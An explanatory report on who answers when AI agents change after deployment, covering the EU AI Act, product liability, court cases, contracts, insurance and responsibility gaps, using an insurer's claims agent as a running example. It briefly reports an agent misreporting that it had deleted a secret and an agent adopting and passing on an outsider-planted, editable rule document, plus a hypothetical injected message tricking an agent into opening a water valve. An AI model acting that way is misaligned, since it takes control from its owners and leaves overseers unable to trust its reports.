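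A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A technically small change can therefore be legally substantial. The modified system needs a new assessment, though Schnurr notes that under general EU product guidance the company need not repeat tests on unaffected parts.

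The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller of general-purpose agents can easily add that sentence to its terms. A customer that ignores it becomes the provider of a high-risk system but has no right to the documents it needs.

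Different rules govern changes to the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, discusses the threshold of one third of the original computing power for treating a modified model as new. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider if

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

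An organisation that becomes a model provider by modifying a model has provider duties only for the modification. If it does not know how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a third of the Commission's general thresholds instead. Those thresholds are 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

### A silent update, a new tool and a fine-tuned model

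Suppose the insurer buys an agent that screens job applicants, and the rules due in December 2027 already apply. The agent is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. Its vendor is the system provider, and the insurer is only the deployer.

If the company that trains the underlying model changes it without notice and the agent starts to rank older applicants lower, the vendor must still ensure that the agent complies, although it did not make the change and may not know about it. Schnurr considers a similar case, in which the vendor itself moves to a newer model and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether that is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates. If it did not, the vendor needs a new assessment. When the model's developer made the change, the vendor cannot begin that assessment until it discovers the change.

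Article 25 requires the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. It does not specifically mention notice of updates, so the vendor has to negotiate for that. The insurer has to monitor the rankings as the instructions require and suspend the agent if it sees the risk. The vendor must tell the insurer if it has to correct a system that breaks the rules, but neither the vendor nor the model supplier has a general duty to announce model changes.

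The model company might even become the provider of the recruitment agent, because the rule on substantial modification covers any "other third-party" that makes such a modification. The duty would then fall on the company that caused the problem. But the rule seems to have been written for firms that adapt a particular system, and a model company could reply that it modified a model used by thousands of customers and did not know about this one.

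Two authorities would also have to investigate the insurer's recruitment agent, because national authorities generally supervise high-risk systems and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The national authority would have the evidence about applicants, while the AI Office would have the powers over the model company. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has also supervised most systems whose provider developed the model, so for an agent like OpenAI's it could examine both the model and the system.

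A new tool is easier to trace, since the insurer adds it knowingly. If the tool only books interviews for candidates whom staff have already chosen, it probably doesn't affect the agent's compliance. If it analyses applicants' video recordings and recommends who would fit the job, the insurer has added a function that the vendor never assessed. In Schnurr's example, a retailer adds such a feature and also starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion. Schnurr considers the combination likely to be a substantial modification. If the insurer's change counted as one, the insurer would become the provider, with duties covering risk management, documentation and monitoring, and would need a written agreement with the video tool's supplier. The supplier would not have to make this agreement if it offered the tool under a free and open-source licence.

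The test is harder to apply to configuration changes that add no tool. Schnurr asks whether a deployer modifies a system when it lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off can change who gets an interview as much as adding a tool can. Calling it a substantial modification would turn many ordinary customers into providers. The vendor also chose to offer the setting and could have assessed its full range.

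Now suppose the insurer fine-tunes the model on 50,000 past applications of about 2,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 100 billion parameters this takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, about 170,000 times what the insurer used, so the insurer is far from being a model provider.

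The insurer may still become the provider of the recruitment agent. Past applications reflect past hiring, so a model trained on them could favour people like those the insurer used to employ. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that may affect compliance, but is less certain about periodic retraining on fresh data of the same kind. The compute threshold is better understood as a way to keep thousands of small modifiers out of rules written for large laboratories. It is a poor guide to these risks, and the test for substantial modification deals with the effect on people.

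### Plans approved before the change

Providers can avoid some of this uncertainty by describing future changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after launch do not count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the initial assessment and documented them. The general definition of substantial modification also excludes other updates that were "foreseen or planned" in that assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer later changes that require a new assessment.

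The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for authorising planned changes to medical devices in advance. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make; a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each must achieve; and an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may need one.

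The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer relies on it, whereas under the AI Act most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Such a provider could write a plan loose enough to cover almost any new model, and an authority might not examine it until something went wrong. FDA review is slower and more expensive, which would be hard to justify for every office agent, but it gives manufacturers less freedom to decide what counts as a planned change.

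A plan of this kind could work for the recruitment agent. The vendor might state that it will move to a newer model only after running 2,000 past applications through both versions, and only if no age group's chance of being shortlisted falls by more than two percentage points. The vendor would need to use a dated model version, because with an alias another company decides when the model changes. Device manufacturers usually retrain their own models, so this is less of a problem for them.

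Even when a provider follows its plan, an update can have effects on other systems that the plan misses. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so it may perform worse even though it has not changed. Neither system, considered alone, has been substantially modified. An agent that passes its results to other agents creates the same problem, so a plan should also require the provider to warn whoever receives the system's output about changes.

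### Bank guidance on model risk

US bank regulators hold a bank responsible for the lending decisions it makes with a model, even if another company trained the model. Under guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011, a bank should validate its models, monitor them in use and have them challenged by qualified people who did not build them. This includes models bought from vendors. For those, the bank should obtain evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, check the model against the bank's own results, and have a plan in case the vendor stops supporting it.

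If this approach applied to agents, it would give deployers more to do than Article 26 does, and large banks would have a reason to demand notice and test results from their suppliers. But in 2026 the regulators replaced the guidance with a revised version, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. The revised version appears to exclude generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. A bank may therefore have more specific guidance for a credit scorecard that changes once a year than for an agent whose model changes every few months.

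The exclusion is understandable, because the older methods suit credit scorecards much better than agents. Applying them unchanged could create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety. Banks still can't ignore the risk, because their general duty to operate safely applies. But the exclusion removes the clearest existing example of a regulator expecting the user of a bought model to test it continuously.

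### Whether the AI Act treats agents as fixed products

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is built around artefacts, meaning distinct models and systems whose risks a provider can identify and assign before they reach the market. But an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it acquires later. If the insurer gave its claims agent access to bank details, the risk would increase, but the agent's legal category and the duties attached to it would stay the same, because the category depends mainly on intended use.

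They also object that the Act requires little of deployers, even though deployers control those permissions. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it may miss harms caused by how a customer connects the agent to other systems. In their reading, providers must design and explain human oversight measures, but deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice".

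The EU AI Act expects systems to change. Article 9 requires a continuous risk management process over the whole life of the system. The rules on substantial modification compare a changed system with the one the provider assessed, and Article 25 can give a deployer the full duties of a provider if it changes the system enough. A deployer that uses the system as supplied has lighter duties because it has changed less.

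The claim about oversight measures also seems too strong. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and those instructions must describe the human oversight measures. The article leaves a deployer free to organise its own staff "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense unless the deployer has to implement those measures. If the recruitment agent's instructions require a person to review every rejection, the insurer cannot decide to skip the review.

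The reply is much weaker where the provider's instructions are vague, because the deployer's duties are then vague too. It also fails for agents that are never classed as high-risk. A general test of deployers' conduct after launch does not help the insurer's policyholders if the test does not cover household claims.

California and New York avoid having to classify uses by placing duties on large AI developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this leaves out smaller companies that build or deploy highly capable agents. These laws would bring the insurer's model provider under supervision whatever the agent was used for, but the insurer could still raise the payment limit, add a tool or stop requiring a handler's approval without any new duty under them.

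## Liability, contracts and insurance after an agent causes harm

Rules on testing and oversight do not compensate a policyholder harmed by the claims agent. The policyholder would normally turn to the insurer first, because the two have a contract. If the agent refuses a valid €480 claim, the insurer still owes the €480, whether the mistake came from the model, the document reader or a handler. The policyholder has no contract with the companies that supplied the model and document reader, so a claim against them needs another legal basis.

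### Legal routes to each party

A claimant could sue for negligence. According to a California Legislature analysis, a claimant in that state must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The claimant might argue that the model provider released a new version without tests that any careful developer would have run.

Negligence is difficult to prove while developers still disagree about which tests are reasonable. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo considers US courts unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without fault) on AI makers, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Anat Lior, another law professor, replies that courts do not always need to look inside the system. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A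 court might similarly infer fault if an agent pays the same invoice five times, but probably not if it flags slightly fewer suspicious invoices than before.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI disrupts liability law less than people assume. Agency law may test that view, because it makes a person or company answer for those who act on its behalf, but software is not a legal person. A court therefore has to decide whose act the agent's action was. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's note, suggests that the answer will depend on how much authority the user delegated and whether the set-up gave others reason to rely on the agent. Suppose a policyholder's own AI assistant accepts €300 from the insurer's claims agent for damage worth €900. The insurer would argue that the policyholder had authorised the assistant to settle, and the policyholder could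 reply that no human saw the terms. The law on this is unsettled.

Public authorities can also use consumer law. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They may be considering action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

### Software under the EU Product Liability Directive

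Under product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's *liability for defective products* (2024), applies this rule to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the meaning of "product" uncertain.

According to the European Parliament's legal summary *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claims agent is already in use, so the older rules apply to it for now. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly put into service on the day of the modification. An update in 2027 could therefore bring the agent under the new rules, but only if it counts as a substantial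 modification.

The insurer is a manufacturer because the definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use, as the insurer did with the claims agent. The model provider and the document reader's supplier can be liable as manufacturers of components. Free and open-source software from outside any commercial activity is exempt, so if the insurer built its agent on a volunteer project, the insurer rather than the volunteers would be liable for that project's defects.

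The directive compensates only people, and only for certain kinds of damage. Most of the claims agent's likely mistakes fall outside it:

| Harm | Does the directive apply? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid claim | No, the loss is purely financial | The policyholder's contract with the insurer |
| The agent emails a medical report to a stranger | No, this is a breach of privacy | EU data protection law |
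| The agent pays 40 bad claims a month | No, the loss is financial and falls on a company | The insurer's contracts with its suppliers |
| A recruitment agent ranks older applicants lower | No, this is discrimination | Employment law |
| The agent destroys a policyholder's private photos | Yes, but there may be no loss if a free backup exists | Negligence or contract |
| The agent causes a flood in a policyholder's home | Yes | Negligence or contract |

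Suppose that in 2027 the insurer launches a new claims agent and connects it to smart water valves so that it can shut off the supply when a pipe bursts. After a model update, the agent reopens a valve before the plumber has finished, and the water does €8,000 of damage to the policyholder's home.

### Defects that arrive with an update

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went into service. The European Union removed this defence for defects caused by software, updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself, or if it authorises or consents to another company's updates. If the insurer agreed that its platform provider could choose the model version, it probably consented to the update that caused the flood.

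The platform and model providers can also still update their own products. If defects in their components made the agent defective, the policyholder could demand the full €8,000 from any of the liable companies and leave them to divide the cost. The directive's explanatory recitals give the example of a television sold with a video application that the buyer downloads from another company. The television's manufacturer and the application's manufacturer are both liable for defects in the application.

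The model provider would have a defence, however, because a component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The provider could argue that the insurer should never have let a language model reopen a valve without checking a moisture sensor. That argument would be persuasive if the new version had merely become quicker to treat a job as finished, but much weaker if it had begun to ignore explicit instructions to wait.

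Although the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, a manufacturer that fails to supply one needed for safety can also be liable, and cannot defend itself by showing that the product was safe when it was new. The recitals make an exception where the owner does not install an available update.

Pinning a model version could therefore weaken the insurer's position. If the model provider releases a version that resists a known attack and the insurer stays on the old one, the provider can point out that a fix was available. A better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, but the insurer should still record why it waited and what it did in the meantime, such as sending every valve operation to a handler.

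Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer under the rules. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

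If the insurer had bought a finished claims agent and added the valves itself, it would probably meet both conditions. According to the recitals, a vendor does not consent to a connection just by making it technically possible. A vendor whose agent accepts outside tools could therefore deny responsibility for the valves, unless it had advertised them as part of its product. The insurer could escape liability only by proving that the damage came from a part its modification had not affected.

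### Proving the defect

The policyholder must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be impossible without help, since Anthropic itself took more than a week to find the caching bug in Claude Code. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the policyholder need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant may try to rebut the presumption.

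The European Union also limited some arguments that suppliers of agents might use. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a supplier could not avoid liability just by warning about hidden instructions in a model card. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either. If a fraudster's message tricked the agent into opening the valve, the policyholder could still claim in full.

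A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This test still applies after launch while the manufacturer controls the product, so a provider that keeps updating a model cannot rely only on what researchers knew at launch. Member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

The time limits give companies a reason to keep records for years. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product entered service, and a substantial modification restarts that period. The AI Act's minimum retention period for a high-risk system's logs is only six months. If the insurer deleted its records after six months, it might have no evidence to rebut the policyholder's account.

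### Court rulings against deployers and vendors

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the bereavement-fare case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. The passenger claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a supplier should pay part of the damages.

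*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court similarly held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google both makes the model and runs the service, so the ruling gives little guidance on dividing liability between two companies.

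*Mobley v. Workday* bears more directly on that division. Workday sells personnel software, and Derek Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminated against job applicants by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday was not an employment agency but could be the employers' "agent", meaning the company and not its software. The court thought it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual work of rejecting or advancing candidates.

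In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* describes four other plaintiffs over forty who said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

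According to HR Dive, Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group whatever its purpose. Judge Rita Lin disagreed. She also refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July 2026.

A ruling of 22 June may matter more for other vendors. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday had tried to make its liability under California law depend on that of its customers. The judge held that a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in activities that the law regulates. The allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from California was enough for the California-law claims to continue. The judge dismissed one plaintiff's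 new race claim and struck out the theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the court had not given permission to add either.

The case is far from a verdict. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. It also says that two companies built those features and trained them on different data.

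Workday also says applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, many of the plaintiffs may be complaining about rejections in which the AI had no part. But the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

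The rulings so far make it easier to bring claims against a company that takes over part of a customer's regulated work. A vendor that sells an agent for screening job applicants fits this description well. The company that trained the underlying model fits it less closely, because it sold a general capability and took on no hiring work for any employer.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would now fail in California. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, while the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

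The law leaves companies plenty of room to blame one another. Defendants may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. If a Californian insurer's AI agent caused a flood, the model provider and the insurer could each defend themselves without blaming the AI. The provider could argue that it had no reason to expect its model to control a water valve, and the insurer could argue that the update, which it did not make, caused the damage.

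Srinivasan (2026) points out that both this law and the AI Act assume a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. An agent that calls other companies' tools, which may in turn call others, does not fit this chain well. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make an agent's actions traceable. The resulting records would help the insurer's policyholder more than the ban on blaming the AI would, because the hardest part of the flood case is finding out which company's change opened the valve.

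### Whether the model developer or the deployer should pay

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on the legal site Just Security on 2 December 2026, Rossini (2026) argued that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers. In an earlier article on the same site, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

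The claims agent example gives some support to the view that developers are the hardest to hold liable. The insurer's policyholders have no contract with the model provider and would struggle to prove it was negligent. If they claim under the directive, the provider may blame the insurer's design. The insurer, as the deployer, is easier to identify and has fewer others to blame.

Making model providers pay for some losses can also reduce the total cost of testing. Suppose a model update makes agents less cautious at 1,000 companies, and each would need to spend €5,000 on tests to notice. Together they would spend €5 million. If the provider could find the same problem with one set of tests for €200,000, having it do so would save €4.8 million. But a provider that bears none of its customers' losses has less reason to run those tests.

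One argument for making the deployer pay is that the insurer, as deployer, was the only party that decided to connect the valve and the only one that could have required a moisture reading first. The insurer also earns money from the service, and the people it harms can find it. If the model provider had to pay for every dangerous connection its customers made, it would have to raise prices for careful customers too, or forbid useful work. A deployer that pays first can still try to recover money from its suppliers.

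Lior takes a position between the two, arguing that developers of the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This seems right for the flood, but a court would have to decide how much each choice contributed, which is expensive for a claim of €8,000.

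interface, a European think tank, points to a simpler model in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act. Liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The comparison works best for finished agents that customers can barely change. A car's owner does not normally give it new controls, whereas the insurer chose its agent's tools, instructions and permissions. A rule based only on autonomy would make the developer pay for some of those choices.

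Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the threat of lawsuits also gives leading developers a reason not to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. If a provider tests how often its model acts without asking, a claimant may later demand the results. The directive's presumption against companies that refuse to disclose evidence does not help if the company never ran the test. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand, which would make it harder for developers to benefit from not knowing the risks.

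### What contracts leave with the deployer

Contracts determine much of what a deployer can recover from other companies after it has compensated an injured person. Under the European Union's directive, a contract cannot limit what a company owes that person, but a limit agreed between companies may still determine which of them bears the loss. The directive lets a company that has paid pursue the others that are liable, but leaves the details to national law.

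Suppose the faulty update floods 30 homes and the insurer pays €240,000. The platform provider is responsible for half, but its contract limits its liability to the fees that the insurer paid in the previous twelve months, a common kind of limit in software contracts. The fees were €60,000. If the limit holds, the loss divides as follows:

- platform provider: the lower of €120,000 and €60,000, so €60,000
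- insurer: €240,000 − €60,000 = €180,000

An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs if someone sues that party, could change this result, depending on what it covers. An indemnity against copyright claims would protect the insurer if the agent copied copyrighted text into a letter, but not if it caused a home to flood. The insurer would need one that covers injury and property damage caused by the provider's updates, preferably with a separate, higher limit.

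Small suppliers may instead ask for a waiver. The directive allows a small software company and the manufacturer of the larger product to agree that the manufacturer will not seek to recover compensation from the software company. If the document reader's supplier qualifies and the insurer signs such a waiver, the insurer will also bear the cost of that supplier's defects. Injured people can still claim against the supplier.

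Clauses that seem unrelated to liability can also defeat the insurer's claim. If the contract lets the provider change the service at any time, an update that makes the agent less cautious may not be a breach. If the contract requires the insurer to review outputs, as AgenFleet requires of its clients, the provider can argue that the insurer should have caught the mistake. The insurer could ask the provider to accept in writing that nobody will review payments below €500, and to test its updates on that basis.

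This matters most for the 40 bad payments a month. The directive gives the insurer no claim for purely financial losses, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate them in negligence cases. The insurer therefore depends on its contract with the platform provider, which may deal with the model provider under a separate contract that has its own liability limit. A useful clause would give the insurer notice of any new model version, the right to stay on the old one for a fixed period, and access to logs after an incident. This may be worth more than a higher liability limit, because it lets the insurer stop the losses after a few days.

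A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small company that accepts standard terms online usually cannot. It therefore has to reduce the agent's permissions until it can afford the losses the agent could still cause.

### Insurance

The insurer also buys insurance against its own liabilities, and each policy covers only some kinds of mistake. General liability insurance usually covers injury and property damage, such as damage from the floods. A leaked medical report is more likely to fall under a cyber policy. The bad payments are the insurer's own loss rather than a debt to anyone else, so ordinary liability insurance would not cover them.

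Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add optional exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using standard wordings from the data company Verisk. A policy with such an exclusion might cover a flood caused by a handler's mistake but not one caused by an agent's. If the agent recommends reopening a valve and a tired handler approves it within a second, the company and its insurer could easily disagree about whether the damage arose from AI.

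Insurers have some reason for caution. They normally set prices from past losses, and an update can make last year's losses a poor guide to next year's. One model update could also cause claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas a burst pipe usually affects one building. When a policy excludes these losses, the deployer bears them, or injured people do if the deployer cannot pay.

The directive does not require companies to buy insurance. Member states may use compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent. The European Commission must examine the availability of product liability insurance when it evaluates the directive, but its first evaluation is not due until December 2030.

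Until then, a deployer has to check its insurance cover itself. Policies usually run for a year, during which the agent may receive several new models and tools. The insurer deploying the agent might accurately tell its own insurer in January that the agent pays small household claims, then connect it to the water valves in June. If it does not report the change, it risks a dispute over cover after a flood.

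## Where accountability gaps appear and who should close them

An accountability gap exists when no party has to answer for a harm, or when the party that answers could not have prevented it. Liability law and insurance settle who pays, but they can leave either gap open. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists system updates, model drift, and chains of providers, deployers and users among the conditions that defeat accountability for AI. The insurer's claims agent is exposed to all of these conditions.

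### Five kinds of gap

Sometimes nobody who could answer for an agent knows that it has changed. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stored a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that an outsider had planted and could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. From then on, the outsider could change both agents' rules without the model provider updating the model or the owners changing a setting.

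In other cases people can see the problem but nobody has the power to stop it. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from several organisations interact, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach. Suppose repair firms' pricing agents meet the insurer's agent on an open network and start copying one another's inflated quotes. The insurer can withdraw its own agent, but it has no authority over the others, and an open network has no operator that could halt them all.

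A more mundane gap appears when nobody is responsible for a hand-over. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey on who is responsible for agents' identities and access. Security teams led in 28% of organisations, developers in 21%, IT in 19% and identity management specialists in only 9%. In a company where this responsibility is unclear, a developer might build a claims agent for a trial, give it a payment credential and move to another department. Security staff assume that IT has revoked the credential, IT assumes that the developers did, and the agent continues to make payments.

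Accountability gaps also appear between agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an agent that coordinates others has nominal authority over them but little access to their reasoning, while the sub-agents do the work without the wider context.

Even when responsibility is clear in principle, nobody may be able to prove what happened. In the same survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's, and 31% let agents work under human users' identities, so their logs may not show whether an agent or a person made a bad payment. An agent's own report may also be wrong. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which an agent, Ash, reported that it had deleted a secret, but the data was still recoverable.

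Finally, the party held accountable may be unable to fix the fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. Blame falls on the nurse who was supposed to check the recommendation. The nurse can reject the next bad recommendation but cannot change the model. The insurer is in a similar position when a model update makes its agent less cautious.

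### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Three older ideas explain much of this. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) examined one of them, which it called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), after a series of oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks. One common excuse in large organisations is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is often true, but if it clears one person, it clears everyone, and nobody is responsible. The trial agent's forgotten credential invites a similar excuse, since every department can point to another that could have revoked it. Blaming only the company does not solve the problem, because everybody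 in it is then equally guilty or equally excused.

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible if it works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manual transfers control to the operator by letting them predict what the machine will do. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving them waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly held responsible for them.

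This explains changes nobody knew about and actions nobody could stop. But it applies better to an agent's memory than to its model, because the lift rewrote itself, whereas a company decides to release a new model and normally tests it first. After an update, the claims agent's manual is out of date because somebody replaced the model.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

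Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

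The nurse is in a moral crumple zone, and the insurer's claims handlers could easily end up in one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against adding human experts to a chain of agents merely to absorb liability. A handler who approves hundreds of payments a day, most of them harmless, may serve little purpose beyond absorbing liability.

### The argument from control and knowledge

These ideas support an argument that nobody is fully responsible when a changing agent causes harm:

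1. A party is fully responsible for a harm only if it controlled what caused the harm and knew enough to foresee it.
2. The model provider controls its updates but does not know how each deployer has configured its agent.
3. The deployer knows and controls the configuration, but it does not control the updates or know what they change.
4. The harm results from an update and a configuration together.
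5. Therefore no party is fully responsible for the harm.

Matthias defends the first premise as a matter of justice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar view from Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. The other premises fit the insurer's 40 bad payments a month quite well. The model provider made the agent less likely to refer doubtful claims, and the insurer had allowed it to pay them.

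*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think the responsibility gap is impossible to close, from deflationists, who expect existing institutions to cope with it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes a position close to the deflationists', arguing that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

One weakness of the argument is that "no party is fully responsible" does not imply "no party is responsible". If two movers drop a piano because each thought the other had a firm grip, both are partly responsible. Under Thompson's causal test, someone is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without their action. The update and the payment permission both meet this test, because the insurer would have avoided the loss if either had been absent. The parties can therefore still be jointly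 responsible, but joint responsibility is a poor guide to action. Thompson warns that nobody is likely to do anything about a problem when everybody is responsible for it.

The second and third premises also assume that each party's ignorance is fixed. For Thompson, ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, neither company has a good excuse for the bad payments, because the model provider could have expected some customers to rely on the model's caution, and the insurer could have counted its referrals.

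A duty to find out has limits, because a deployer cannot check what its supplier conceals, and some faults are too rare for its tests to catch. When Anthropic's routing error began in August 2025, a deployer sending 1,000 requests would have had only about eight misrouted.

A more radical reply is to reject the first premise and attach responsibility to a role. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, is strictly answerable whether or not anybody carried out the planned inspections. The rule is meant for organisations that keep tidy inspection records without really controlling anything. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) also recommends strict liability, placing it on the people who configure an agent. This does not fully settle who is responsible, because the platform provider also configures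 the agent when it chooses the default settings.

Assigning responsibility by role can create the unfairness that Elish described. It seems acceptable for the insurer, which chose to use an agent, earns money from it and can switch it off. It is much harder to defend for a handler who took the job before the agent was introduced and cannot change its settings. The law is also less strict than these proposals. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, responsibility for an agent's actions or a machine's failure usually depends on what the party could foresee and what precautions it took.

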